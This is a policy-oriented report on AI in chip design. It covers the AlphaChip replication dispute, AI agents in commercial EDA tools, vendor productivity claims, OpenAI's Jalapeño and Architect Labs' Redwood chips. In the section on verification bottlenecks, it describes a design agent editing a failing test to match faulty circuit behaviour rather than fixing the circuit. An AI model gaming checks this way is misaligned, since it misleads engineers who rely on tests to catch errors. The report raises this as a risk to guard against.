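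Goldie and colleagues replied that the 2023 experiment was badly designed because it removed the information by stacking every cell on a single point, which they say produced useless clusters. They ran their own test on a block from a newer TPU, skipping the step, and got 0.8% less wire and a total timing shortfall about 5% larger. A reader commenting on Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* objected that the test used only one small, sparse block, on which almost any layout might do well.

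The San Diego group's newer test supports Google here. On Ariane at 7 nm, the layout made without initial positions needed 5% less wire than the one made with them. Runs vary by a few per cent, so using initial positions probably doesn't matter much, at least on this circuit. Google should still have described the step, and the addendum now does.

### Secret data and undisclosed interests

Each side has complained that it can't check the other's work. Google says it published all of its reinforcement learning code and that a second team inside the company reproduced the results before the release. Critics reply that a full replication also needs the TPU blocks, the 20 blocks used for pre-training and the original annealing program. They also found that the public code differs from the *Nature* paper. For example, the paper weights each connection by the number of registers along it, but the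 code counts only direct connections.

Goldie and colleagues say they asked the San Diego group more than ten times for the 45 nm circuit files behind its 2023 results and never received them. The group now publishes its test cases, scripts and results, although the 12 nm figures are scaled to protect the foundry's secrets. It admits that nobody can regenerate the clustered circuits from 2023, because the clustering program produces a different result each time it runs.

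The question of undisclosed interests mostly concerns Markov, who works for Synopsys, a seller of competing layout tools. He also co-wrote the Stronger Baselines draft that his article treats as independent evidence. Goldie and colleagues say the magazine version disclosed neither fact, though his preprint states both. The omission matters because *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* relies on agreement between separate teams, and Markov, its author, belonged to one of them. By 2026 the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the magazine, had attached an expression of concern to the article and was investigating its content and disclosures.

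Almost everyone else involved has a stake too. Kahng helped write RePlAce, which Google claimed to have beaten, and he supervised Markov's doctorate. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own paper, and Goldie and Mirhoseini also have a chip design company. Measurements that other people can repeat therefore deserve the most weight, and the San Diego group has published far more of them than Google has.

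### A stronger version of simulated annealing

Simulated annealing starts with any legal layout and makes a small random change, such as swapping two macros. If the change lowers the cost, the program keeps it. If the change raises the cost by an amount Δ, the program may still keep it, with a probability that depends on a setting T, the temperature:

$$P(\text{keep}) = e^{-\Delta / T}$$

Keeping some bad changes lets the program escape from a layout that no single small change can improve. The temperature, T, falls during the run, so the program becomes less likely to keep bad changes. Cheng and colleagues start at T = 0.005, where a change that raises the cost by 0.005 has a 37% chance of being kept. At T = 0.0005, the same change has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

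The group's main improvement was to use a 1994 idea known as "go with the winners". The new program runs 80 copies of the search in parallel and pauses them nine times. At each pause, it copies each of the eight best layouts to ten of the searches, and all 80 then continue separately. It reached a proxy cost up to 26% lower than the group's 2023 program did in the same time, with a quarter of the processors. Repeating a run with the same settings also gives exactly the same result.

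### What the updated assessment found

The main comparison covers three open-source designs: Ariane with 133 macros, BlackParrot with 220 and MemPool Group with 324. The group laid out each design at 45 nm, 12 nm and 7 nm, for nine cases in total, and ran every layout through the full Cadence flow to the end of routing.

Annealing had the best proxy cost, the measure AlphaChip trains on, in six of the nine cases. AlphaChip with Google's weights was best in two, and AlphaChip trained from scratch in one. Some of the margins were tiny, such as 0.692 against 0.695 on Ariane at 12 nm, but on BlackParrot at 12 nm annealing scored 0.683 and AlphaChip 0.825. AlphaChip did best on MemPool Group, the largest design.

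On the finished layouts, annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases. The group counted six cases in which AlphaChip had the smaller total timing violation, though its results table seems to show five. Human experts from IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego also took part, spending less than 12 hours on each design. Their layouts beat AlphaChip's in five of the six cases that used the two larger designs. Cadence's commercial placer used the least wire in eight of the nine cases.

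The results for BlackParrot at 7 nm are among AlphaChip's worst, but they show how the methods can compare:

| Method | Wire (metres) | Total timing shortfall (ns) | Time to place macros (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 11.4 | 2,044 | 56 |
| AlphaChip, Google's weights | 8.9 | 1,449 | 58 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 425 | 10 |
| RePlAce | 6.7 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Human expert | 6.5 | 357 | under 12 |
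| Cadence's placer | 6.1 | 240 | 0.65 |

At 45 nm, AlphaChip's timing shortfall on the same design was about half of annealing's, and the human expert's was about a fifth of AlphaChip's. Timing results varied widely between runs. When the group trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane at 7 nm, the total shortfall ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Across ten annealing runs with different random seeds, it ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds. A lead in a single run is therefore weak evidence for either method. The same caution applies to the timing gains in Google's *Nature* paper, which came from only five blocks.

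Proxy cost still predicts timing poorly at 7 nm, where Google's point about adjusting the formula for 45 nm doesn't apply. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, its rank correlation rose to 0.40 with final wirelength and 0.32 with power, but was only 0.09 with total timing violations. A better search for low proxy cost would probably shorten the wires a little and barely improve timing.

AlphaChip used far more computing than the other methods. To compare runs on different hardware, the group counted one GPU as ten processor cores, as Google had done. On BlackParrot at 45 nm, AlphaChip with Google's weights took about 21,500 CPU-hours, annealing took 896 and Cadence's placer took under 3. At the cloud prices the group quotes, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. A company about to spend $40 million on masks would readily pay the difference for a better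 layout, but in most of these tests the extra computing didn't produce one.

Google says it has used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros, so the group also built a version of Google's 7 nm Ariane four times as large, with 532 macros. Training AlphaChip from scratch failed. Starting from Google's weights, it produced a layout after 189 hours, while annealing took 10 hours and used 12% less wire. AlphaChip's wirelength grew 3.7% faster than the size of the design and annealing's grew 6.4% faster, so the gap between them might close on bigger blocks. However, the test design was four copies of a small core, which is not much like a real block of that size.

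### What nobody outside Google has tested

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns Google's own TPU blocks. In Google's 2020 blind test, AlphaChip beat two commercial placers by wide margins, which points the opposite way from the San Diego results. Both could be correct. TPU blocks may suit AlphaChip because Google trained it on similar ones. Markov estimates that they are only about 60% full, which is loose by industry standards and might make commercial tools harder to set up well. He also suggests that Google may be using an in-house tool on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call that absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts. Their point is reasonable, but a layout can be good enough to manufacture without being better than the alternatives.

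The version Google uses today may also be better than the one in these tests. Google now recommends DREAMPlace, a fast academic program, for positioning the small cells. Cheng and colleagues left it out because they wanted to test the 2021 claims, not a mixture of methods. That was the right choice for judging the *Nature* paper, but the tests don't show how good the current system is.

Google could settle much of this by running AlphaChip on public test circuits. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for such results in 2024, but they didn't provide any. The magazine's editor-in-chief then invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical reply for peer review. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside replication as of November 2025. In 2026 a vice-president at Synopsys said that attempts to use reinforcement learning in core design algorithms hadn't really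 worked out, though Synopsys is a competitor.

### What a policymaker can take from this

Google DeepMind calls AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman." The public evidence supports the narrower claim that Google's engineers preferred these layouts to their own on many TPU blocks. It doesn't show that the method beats skilled people in general or the best ordinary software. An official assessing a similar claim about another system could ask how it did on public designs, whether it was compared with the best available software, and whether anyone measured the routed layout or only a proxy.

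The dispute makes AlphaChip look less important for export policy. Even if Google had kept its code secret, a rival could have matched it on most of these tests with annealing, which anyone can program from published descriptions. Cadence's placer, which the US government can restrict, did best on wirelength. RePlAce is free and came within about 10% of the Cadence placer's wirelength for BlackParrot at 7 nm, though with a much larger timing shortfall. RePlAce's figures also depend on Cadence software, which the group used to place the small cells and route the wires for every method it compared.

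AlphaChip's weak results against older software cover only one step of layout, so they are poor evidence about newer kinds of AI, such as design agents that run the whole set of commercial tools.

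## AI in commercial design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens

Most chip companies will probably first encounter AI in the design software they already license. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens hold about three-quarters of that market and have released two generations of AI products. The older products search for the settings that make an existing design tool work best. The newer ones are design agents, which matter more for compute governance because they could either make chip designers more dependent on these three vendors or make it easier to leave them.

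### Searching over a tool's settings

Layout tools have many settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells, how much safety margin to leave on the clock and how far to trade speed for lower power. The settings interact, so tuning them one at a time doesn't work well. With 20 settings and four sensible values for each, there are 4<sup>20</sup> combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and one run on a large block can take a day. An engineer working by hand relies on experience and tries a handful of combinations.

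Synopsys DSO.ai and Cadence Cerebrus automate this trial and error in a loop:

1. The engineer states the goal, such as meeting a clock speed with the least power, and says which settings the program may change.
2. The program starts a batch of tool runs in parallel, each with different settings.
3. As the runs finish, it reads the tool's reports and combines power, timing and area into one score per run.
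4. It chooses the next batch using those scores. If tightly packed layouts came out small but late, and loose ones came out large but on time, it tries densities in between.
5. It repeats this until the scores stop improving or the computing budget runs out.

Programs of this kind differ mainly in how they choose the next batch of runs. Bayesian optimisation, a common method, fits a statistical model to the finished runs. The model predicts the score of an untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tries combinations that seem likely to score well or to improve the model.

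A settings search scores each attempt with the commercial tool's own results. This avoids the weakness that hurt Google's AlphaChip, which learned from a rough estimate that tracked timing poorly. The more accurate scoring takes more computing time, because every attempt is a full run of the tool.

The search can't change the RTL code, so it can't fix a bug or a badly structured circuit. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* compares AI of this generation, which it dates to 2018–2023, to a consultant who offers suggestions while a human runs the process. The search also leaves the customer as dependent on the vendor as before, or slightly more so, because each extra attempt uses the vendor's software.

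### From a written task to checked RTL

Design agents work on the circuit itself. Synopsys calls its agents AgentEngineer. Cadence sells ChipStack for the early design stages, and Siemens has added agents to Questa One, its verification software, and built a wider agent system called Fuse. Synopsys' *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems* describes an agent that covers the whole route from a specification to tested code. Suppose an engineer asks such an agent for a queue that holds 16 data items, delivers them in order and refuses new ones when full. The work would go roughly like this:

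1. The agent turns the request into a list of requirements, including ones the engineer may have left vague, such as what happens to waiting items when the chip resets.
2. It writes the RTL and compiles it. If the compiler reports errors, the agent corrects the code and tries again.
3. It drafts a test plan: fill the queue, empty it, add and remove an item on the same clock cycle, reset it when half full.
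4. It writes a testbench, a program that feeds signals to the simulated circuit and compares the outputs with the right answers.
5. It runs the simulation. If a seventeenth item overwrites the first, the agent traces the wrong output back through the recorded signals to the faulty line, changes it and runs the tests again.
6. It writes assertions, which are precise rules such as "never accept an item when full". A formal verification tool then tries to prove each rule, or finds a sequence of inputs that breaks it.
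7. It measures coverage, the share of the circuit's code and planned situations that the tests have exercised, and writes more tests to fill the gaps.
8. It passes the code, tests and reports to an engineer for review.

Researchers have built separate systems for most of these steps. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* describes the repair work as two loops, a fast one that uses compiler messages and a slow one that uses simulation. Running the fast loop first saves money because the agent never simulates code that doesn't compile.

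A language model can produce a wrong circuit that looks right, so conventional tools such as simulators, provers and timing checkers accept or reject what it proposes. Siemens (2026) says its newest agents check their work against its established engines at every step. Synopsys customers can also set checkpoints, according to Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys’ AgentEngineer*.

### Who is using the agents

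Nvidia, an early user of Synopsys's AgentEngineer, was piloting it for formal verification in October 2025, according to Enterprise AI World's *Synopsys and NVIDIA Collaborate to Deliver Agentic AI Accelerated Computing*. Two months later Nvidia bought $2 billion of Synopsys stock, which ITPro's *Nvidia buys $2bn worth of Synopsys in "huge deal"* links to a multi-year partnership on engineering software.

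All three vendors announced more autonomous agents in July 2026 at DAC, the industry's main design conference. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026), an analyst's note, lists a Synopsys verification agent, Siemens' self-checking additions to Fuse, and Cadence's AuraStack, which completed a set of agents reaching from the chip to the whole system. All of them use Nvidia's agent software. In the same week, Synopsys (2026) announced two agent workflows on Microsoft's Discovery platform. AMD was already using the workflows, and other companies could evaluate them.

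In September Synopsys launched Autopilot, a platform that coordinates its agents. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that there are seven specialised agents and that Synopsys expected general availability by the end of 2026. Few customers can have finished a chip with the full platform so soon after its launch. A pilot or evaluation shows interest, but moving from there to routine use can take a company a whole design cycle.

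### The OpenAI and Synopsys model

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys announced a multi-year agreement to build GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model for chip design (reproduced in Design & Reuse, *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*). Under the agreement, OpenAI licenses Synopsys's tools to develop the model, and the companies sell it together and share revenue.

The licence is the most informative part because it shows that the partners want a model that has learned to run the design tools, interpret their reports and improve a design over many attempts. Existing agents use a general-purpose model that knows the tools mainly from reading about them. Learning to use them requires access to the tools themselves. Timing and power reports give exact feedback, so chip design probably suits this kind of training better than most engineering work.

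GPT-Synopsys will run on computers that OpenAI hosts, and customers will buy computing, the model and tool licences as one bundle. The companies promise not to train on customers' data, which matters to chip designers because their RTL is among their most valuable secrets. Some large semiconductor companies had begun early trials by the time of the announcement. The announcement gave no price or release date.

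### What the vendors' figures measure

Synopsys has published the most numbers. These come from its July releases and from Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, a reprint of its September one:

| Synopsys's figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 times faster | Time to reach validated RTL in one verification workflow |
| 20% higher | Test coverage in the same workflow |
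| Up to 40% shorter | Cycle time for debugging, from initial results |
| Up to 3 times higher | Productivity in analog and mixed-signal design, which covers circuits that handle continuous signals |
| 30% higher | Engineering productivity at customers, with no single task named |
| 2 times better | Token efficiency, which affects what the agent costs to run |

The claimed speedup of up to 50 times attracts the most attention. Synopsys (2026) says the workflow turns weeks of manual work into hours, and a 50-fold speedup would cut two 40-hour weeks to about an hour and a half. However, the figure is a best case for one workflow. Synopsys's July release applied it to the time to validated RTL, while the September release applied it to "verification closure", which many readers would take to mean the end of verification for a chip.

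Its effect on a whole project depends on how much of the schedule it touches. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Kundojjala and colleagues put verification at about 65% of design time. If agents made all of it 50 times faster, an 18-month project would run 2.8 times faster and finish in six and a half months. If the same speedup applied to only a tenth of the schedule, the project would run 1.1 times faster and save less than two months. These estimates are rough because real design steps overlap, but they show that a large speedup in one part of the work can shorten the whole project only slightly.

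The vendors' results are hard to compare. Cadence reports productivity gains for ChipStack on selected early-stage tasks, and Siemens describes agents that help plan, run and debug tests. Wang (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *Between Spark and Silicon* that it is wrong to rank these gains or multiply them together because the vendors use different baselines, task boundaries and standards of acceptance.

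### Evidence from outside the vendors

Public benchmarks have moved closer to real engineering. VerilogEval, an early benchmark, asked a model to write small circuits and compared their behaviour with a reference. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now several generations old, passed about 63% of it. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* criticises the benchmark for testing single modules, which misses the faults that appear when modules interact.

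Newer benchmarks test more of the job. CVDP covers a wider range of design and verification problems. In HWE-Bench, an agent has to fix a hardware bug in a whole code repository. CLOSER-Bench sets a budget and tests the work from specification through RTL to physical layout. Wang regards these benchmarks as useful evidence that agents can write, repair and check designs, but says they don't establish whether agents make a design easier to maintain for years or deliver a working chip. Benchmark makers have to use designs they can share, while vendors' agents work on private ones, so a good score is better evidence about the underlying model than about AgentEngineer or ChipStack.

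An expert workshop gave a more cautious picture, though an older one. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) brought together more than 130 people from machine learning and chip design in December 2024. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*, record four obstacles that came up across the field:

- **Generalisation:** a model trained on some designs often fails on different ones, or on a new process node.
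- **Scale:** AI methods struggled with detailed routing on large designs.
- **Data:** good design data is scarce, and companies rarely release it.
- **Integration:** tools from different steps didn't connect well enough for AI to run the whole process.

Integration has improved most since the workshop, which listed agents that automate layout tasks as a future direction. Within two years, all three vendors were selling agents. The data problem has probably changed least, because companies still have the same reasons for secrecy. The report also warns that AI's computing costs could shut out smaller organisations. The report aimed to advise a research funder, which gives its authors some reason to stress unsolved problems. But one of them works for Cadence, and their preference for combining AI with conventional algorithms matches what the vendors went on to build.

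The 2024 Wilson Research Group study, an industry survey, found that 14% of chips worked the first time and that 75% of custom chip projects ran late. Wang points out that the results are self-reported, that a vendor paid for the study, and that changes in the mix or ambition of projects can affect the numbers.

The survey was too early to measure the agents' effect, but settings-search products were already on sale, and first-time success had fallen over the previous two years. That decline is weak evidence against those products, because a search for lower power doesn't look for logic errors and chips were getting more complex. It suggests, though, that first-generation AI did not address the industry's most expensive problem. If verification agents work as advertised, later editions of the survey should show higher first-time success.

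### Why faster code can leave the schedule unchanged

An agent that writes RTL in minutes speeds up a small part of the work. Someone still has to verify the code, and Wang gives several reasons why verification can become harder.

Specifications are often vague. An engineer may ask an agent to "preserve throughput", which could mean one transfer on every clock cycle, an average rate over bursts of traffic, or a limit on delay. The agent picks one meaning and uses it for both the circuit and the tests, so the circuit can pass every test and still be wrong for the chip around it. Adding a second agent as a reviewer helps less than it seems to, because the two may share training data and make the same mistake.

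An agent may also change the test when it should fix the circuit. In the queue example, it could decide that overwriting the oldest item is acceptable and edit the failing test to match. Sometimes a test really is faulty, but editing it changes the specification, so a person should approve the edit separately.

Each edit also makes old evidence stale. Wang represents a project as a graph in which an arrow runs from each input to every result that depends on it. If Δ is the set of things that changed, the results that engineers can no longer rely on are:

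$$I(\Delta) = \{\, v : \text{a path of arrows leads from some } d \in \Delta \text{ to } v \,\}$$

If an agent changes how a queue resets, the checks to redo include the queue's own tests, any proof about a neighbouring block that assumed the old behaviour, and the timing analysis of the layout. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much checking it requires. Changing one line on a control signal that feeds thousands of gates can force engineers to redo the placement, while a long rewrite of an adder may leave everything around it valid. An agent that makes ten times as many edits could therefore create much more than ten times the checking, or much less.

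Finally, a team can check only so many designs. With ten licences for a synthesis tool and four hours per run, it can finish 60 runs a day, so if an agent produces 100 versions a day, the backlog grows by 40 a day. Wang would measure productivity by how long it takes to get a change accepted, and would keep the tests and constraints where the agent can read but not alter them.

The vendors say their agents now check designs too. This helps with part of the verification bottleneck, because writing testbenches and tracing failures is slow work that agents appear to do well, and Synopsys's largest claimed gain is in verification. But no agent can work out from the code alone what the customer wanted. If verification comes to take little effort, the bottleneck will probably move to writing precise specifications and to human review. Fabrication after tape-out will still take as long as before.

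### Will agents deepen dependence on three vendors?

The first argument that they will is that the agents rely on the vendors' existing software. Downing (2026) writes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the new agents "all answer to older tools". An agent that tries 50 versions of a block where an engineer tried five uses ten times as many tool runs. Synopsys says Autopilot reaches its software through privileged interfaces, so a rival's agent may get slower or less complete access to the same tools.

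OpenAI has some of the strongest general-purpose models in the world, but it still licensed Synopsys's tools to build a model for chip design. This is perhaps the best evidence that access to commercial design tools matters. A company without that access would have a harder time training an equivalent model.

A customer that installs design software on its own computers can often keep using it until the licence runs out. With GPT-Synopsys, a hosted model, OpenAI could cut off a customer the same day, and the hosts would know who was using it. A government that already restricts sales of design tools to China might find a hosted model easier to police than installed software. But the planned audit and access controls are meant to protect customers, so using them for export enforcement would need new rules.

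Nvidia would also gain influence. It supplies the software underlying all three vendors' agents and owns part of Synopsys, while many of the vendors' customers design chips that compete with Nvidia's.

The opposing case is that general-purpose models can work with any vendor's tools. Engineers spend years learning one vendor's commands, which makes switching expensive. A model that knows every vendor's commands could translate a company's scripts, helping it move between the three firms or get better results from weaker Chinese and open-source tools. Synopsys already lets Autopilot customers use third-party models, and firms outside the big three also sell agents. One of them, ChipAgents, announced a collaboration with the Japanese chipmaker Renesas in November 2026.

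The same month, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in its own chip, open-source processor cores and AMD's products. The AMD work is the most relevant to dependence. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship graphics processor, which engineers had already optimised heavily, and improved power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI says this took under five months and matched about a year of normal progress, and AMD put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture.

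RTL is text, so a model can rewrite it without any vendor's agent. A designer limited to a layout tool that gives 10% worse results might recover much of that loss with better RTL. But AMD's engineers still needed reliable tools to measure each gain and prove that the rewritten circuit behaved like the original. Competitors with better layout tools could use the same models, which would restore the gap. The 14% gain was also the best result, and gains on AMD's next general-purpose processor were in single digits.

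Both arguments can hold at once, because they apply to different stages. General-purpose models could take a good deal of the vendors' business in writing and testing RTL, where customers may come to see a vendor's agent as one option among several. For sign-off, the foundries specify the tools. A language model could help programmers write a new sign-off tool, but they would still need the foundry's data to calibrate it and the foundry's approval before any customer relied on its results. Agents therefore weaken the vendors' control over the stages that a government would find hardest to police anyway, and leave it strongest at sign-off, the last step before manufacturing.

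## Two AI chips designed with heavy AI help

AlphaChip and the vendors' agents mostly help companies that already design chips. In 2026 two newcomers announced AI chips and credited AI with much of the speed of their design work. OpenAI's Jalapeño is a working chip, and AI did a limited part of its design. AI designed almost all of Architect Labs' Redwood, but nobody has manufactured it.

### What OpenAI's nine months covered

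Jalapeño is built for inference (answering users with a finished model), not for training. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it on 24 June with Broadcom, a US company that helps other firms turn their designs into chips. The project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which OpenAI believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip.

Those nine months cover only part of the project. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the first hiring to mid-2024 and the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months later. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from the industry's August conference, OpenAI had an architecture concept in late 2024 and counts the nine months from its first RTL. The RTL work therefore probably began around February 2025.

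Jalapeño took nine months to complete this stage, which Kundojjala and colleagues estimate takes 12 to 24 months. That is very fast for a company's first chip, though an experienced team in a hurry might come close.

### Which parts AI designed

OpenAI began using GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, on the design in early 2025. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), an article on a personal website, summarises what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Business Insider about the method. According to this summary, engineers gave the models components that people had already optimised, and the models used large amounts of computing to search for better versions. Settings-tuning software does the same kind of search, but the models could also change the circuit.

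The models worked mainly on arithmetic circuits. 凤凰网 reports that they redesigned the adders and multipliers inside the matrix unit, which does most of an AI chip's calculations, and the vector unit, which handles most of the rest. One new multiplier took 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15% and kept its speed. OpenAI estimates that AI's changes made the vector unit 13% smaller and the matrix unit 10% smaller, counting only the standard cells, and engineers confirmed the improvements on the finished silicon. In August, Shan and colleagues reported a smaller reduction for the vector unit, 8%, possibly because their figure covers more than the standard cells.

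These savings are a smaller percentage of the whole chip. If, for illustration, the two units filled 40% of the die, making them 10% smaller would free 4% of it. OpenAI used the space it saved to add more computing power.

The time AI saved is harder to establish. Shan and colleagues treat the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Brockman spoke of saving weeks. If AI saved six weeks, the team would have needed about ten and a half months without it, still less than the 12 months at the bottom of the usual range. So most of the speed probably came from other sources. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's experience and close work between its own hardware and software teams.

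However, a project starting today would have much stronger models than GPT-4o for the whole design, so Jalapeño is a poor guide to how much time AI can save now.

### What Broadcom and others supplied

OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom handled the silicon implementation, the stage that turns a circuit description into a layout that can be manufactured, and supplied the network switches that connect the chips. The electronics manufacturer Celestica builds the boards and racks.

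*RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis from 虎嗅网, notes that the team still used standard EDA tools for sign-off. TSMC makes the main die on N3P, a version of its 3 nm process, and the package uses TSMC's CoWoS technology. Each package carries 216 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which Shan and colleagues think Samsung supplies.

So OpenAI needed nearly every scarce input that Nvidia needs. It could get them because it is one of the world's largest buyers of computing, which gives suppliers good reason to reserve capacity for it. A startup with an equally good design would struggle to get the same treatment.

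### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI tested early samples of Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, using three models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with two Nvidia Blackwell systems, the GB200 and the GB300. The work column shows how many times more tokens (the word fragments language models read and write) Jalapeño processed per kilowatt of rated chip power than each Nvidia system, with each system at its best.

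| Model | Nvidia system | Work per kilowatt | Time per request, Jalapeño | Time per request, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 s | 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 s | 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 s | 5.31 s |

OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño handled up to 104 times as much work per kilowatt. That figure comes from setting the Nvidia system to its fastest response speed, where it does very little work in total. The ratios in the table better indicate what a data centre would gain.

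OpenAI supplied the numbers, and SemiAnalysis staff watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory. Shan and colleagues caution that the test uses single requests of moderate length, which are easier to tune for than the long, many-step sessions of AI agents. They also consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chips a fairer comparison than Blackwell, because Rubin also uses HBM4 and was already starting to ship. Against Nvidia's published Rubin results, Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt, but at about the same cost per token.

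The tests also left out speculative decoding on both sides, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. In a comparison on ServeTheHome's slides where only the GB300 used it, Jalapeño's lead in work per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1 fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times. The lead would presumably grow again once OpenAI adds speculative decoding to Jalapeño.

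Jalapeño wins these tests despite having less raw speed. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists it at 3.4 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) in an 8-bit number format, against 10 for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300. In a 4-bit format the figures are 13.4 and 15. OpenAI's engineers paired each of 64 groups of cores with its own part of the memory, so that data travels less and the cores spend less time waiting. The gains OpenAI credits to AI are in the arithmetic circuits and the software, so people probably chose this memory arrangement. Export rules based on raw speed would rank Jalapeño below the Nvidia chip it beat.

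In late August, OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño and planned to start using the chip in its data centres by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to grow through 2027, with most of the output late in the year. A revised version, which they say does about 25% more work per watt, was already in the factory. OpenAI is keeping the chips for its own use for now (Roach, 2026, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*). It also remains a large customer of Nvidia, partly because Jalapeño isn't designed for training (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*).

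About three and a half years therefore pass between the first hiring and the bulk of production. The nine months from RTL to tape-out make up less than a quarter of that time.

### Redwood: two architects and two weeks

Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, announced Redwood on 27 August 2026. Redwood is an inference accelerator for robots, drones and other devices with a tight power budget. Two human architects wrote the specification, and in under two weeks the company's AI system produced everything else:

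- the RTL
- the test programs and formal proofs used in verification
- the firmware and drivers that control the chip
- the kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation of an AI model on the chip

If the architects change the specification, the system can rebuild and recheck nearly all of the design within 48 hours. Only tests of the complete chip take longer, because of the runtime of the commercial EDA tools.

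So far, Redwood runs on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a finished chip whose logic engineers can rewire by loading a new file. A small version, Redwood Nano, answers prompts with open models such as Alibaba's Qwen on an AMD FPGA running at 250 MHz. Architect Labs showed this live at DAC in July.

The demonstration is better evidence than a high benchmark score. When one AI system writes both the circuit and its tests, running a language model on real hardware provides a partly independent check, because a faulty multiplier would soon corrupt the model's answers. Architect Labs also says that test coverage exceeded 95% on every block and that the first version it loaded onto the FPGA had no bugs, though rare faults can take months of use to appear.

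An FPGA demonstration can't show how the chip would perform after manufacture. Someone would still have to place and route the design with a foundry's process design kit, meet the timing targets and get working chips back. So the company's comparison with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, is a projection. Engineers measured the Jetson, then used the FPGA measurements to calculate how Redwood would perform on Samsung's 8 nm process. The result was 1.75 times the Jetson's throughput with 1.9 times less power, or 3.4 times the performance per watt (the first two figures multiply to 3.3, so the company probably rounded them).

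If the manufactured Redwood chip drew 50% more power than Architect Labs expects, its advantage would fall from 3.4 to about 2.3 times. It would still be ahead, but chips often fall further short of early estimates than that, and its 8 nm process is several generations behind Jalapeño's. Even if the projection is right, Redwood would be a good chip for robots, whereas a leading data-centre chip also needs HBM, advanced packaging and fast links to thousands of other chips.

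### Companies without chip designers

Architect Labs wants a "designless" chip industry, in which a company describes the AI model or other software it wants to run and gets a chip for it. The term is modeled on "fabless", which describes companies such as Nvidia that design chips but don't own factories. Chip companies had to own factories until TSMC offered manufacturing to everyone. Dina (2026), in *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*, reports that the company's backers include Jeff Dean, AlphaChip's senior author.

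Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's lead authors, Goldie and Mirhoseini, has the same aim and far more money. It raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, according to 虎嗅网. The founders describe their plans in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI*, an interview by Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company. They will first sell faster chip design to existing chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and MediaTek. They later want to serve anyone who runs one kind of software on a large enough scale to benefit from a custom chip. Goldie argues that such customers shouldn't need in-house teams of hundreds or thousands of experts.

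The founders plan to train their systems mostly on synthetic data, because customers' designs must stay private and open-source ones aren't very useful. In 2026 they released a language model that cost $32 million to develop, according to Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. An internal version runs the company's chip design platform. The company published the model's coding scores but no results on chip design, so it is hard to judge how close the platform is to replacing a design team.

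Under the "designless" approach, a company that sells finished designs competes with established chip designers, which hold the best data on how real chips succeed and fail. 虎嗅网 expects this to make partnerships and data harder to get. "Designless" companies would also depend on whoever runs the AI system. If most small chip projects went through two or three firms running such systems, a government might find it easier to watch those firms than to watch every customer.

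### Do better chips and better AI speed each other up?

Goldie and Mirhoseini named their company after a loop in which better chips allow developers to train better AI, which then designs the next chips faster. In their 2025 paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. They argue that the hardware loops would start more gradually than the software loop but could still reach very fast rates of progress.

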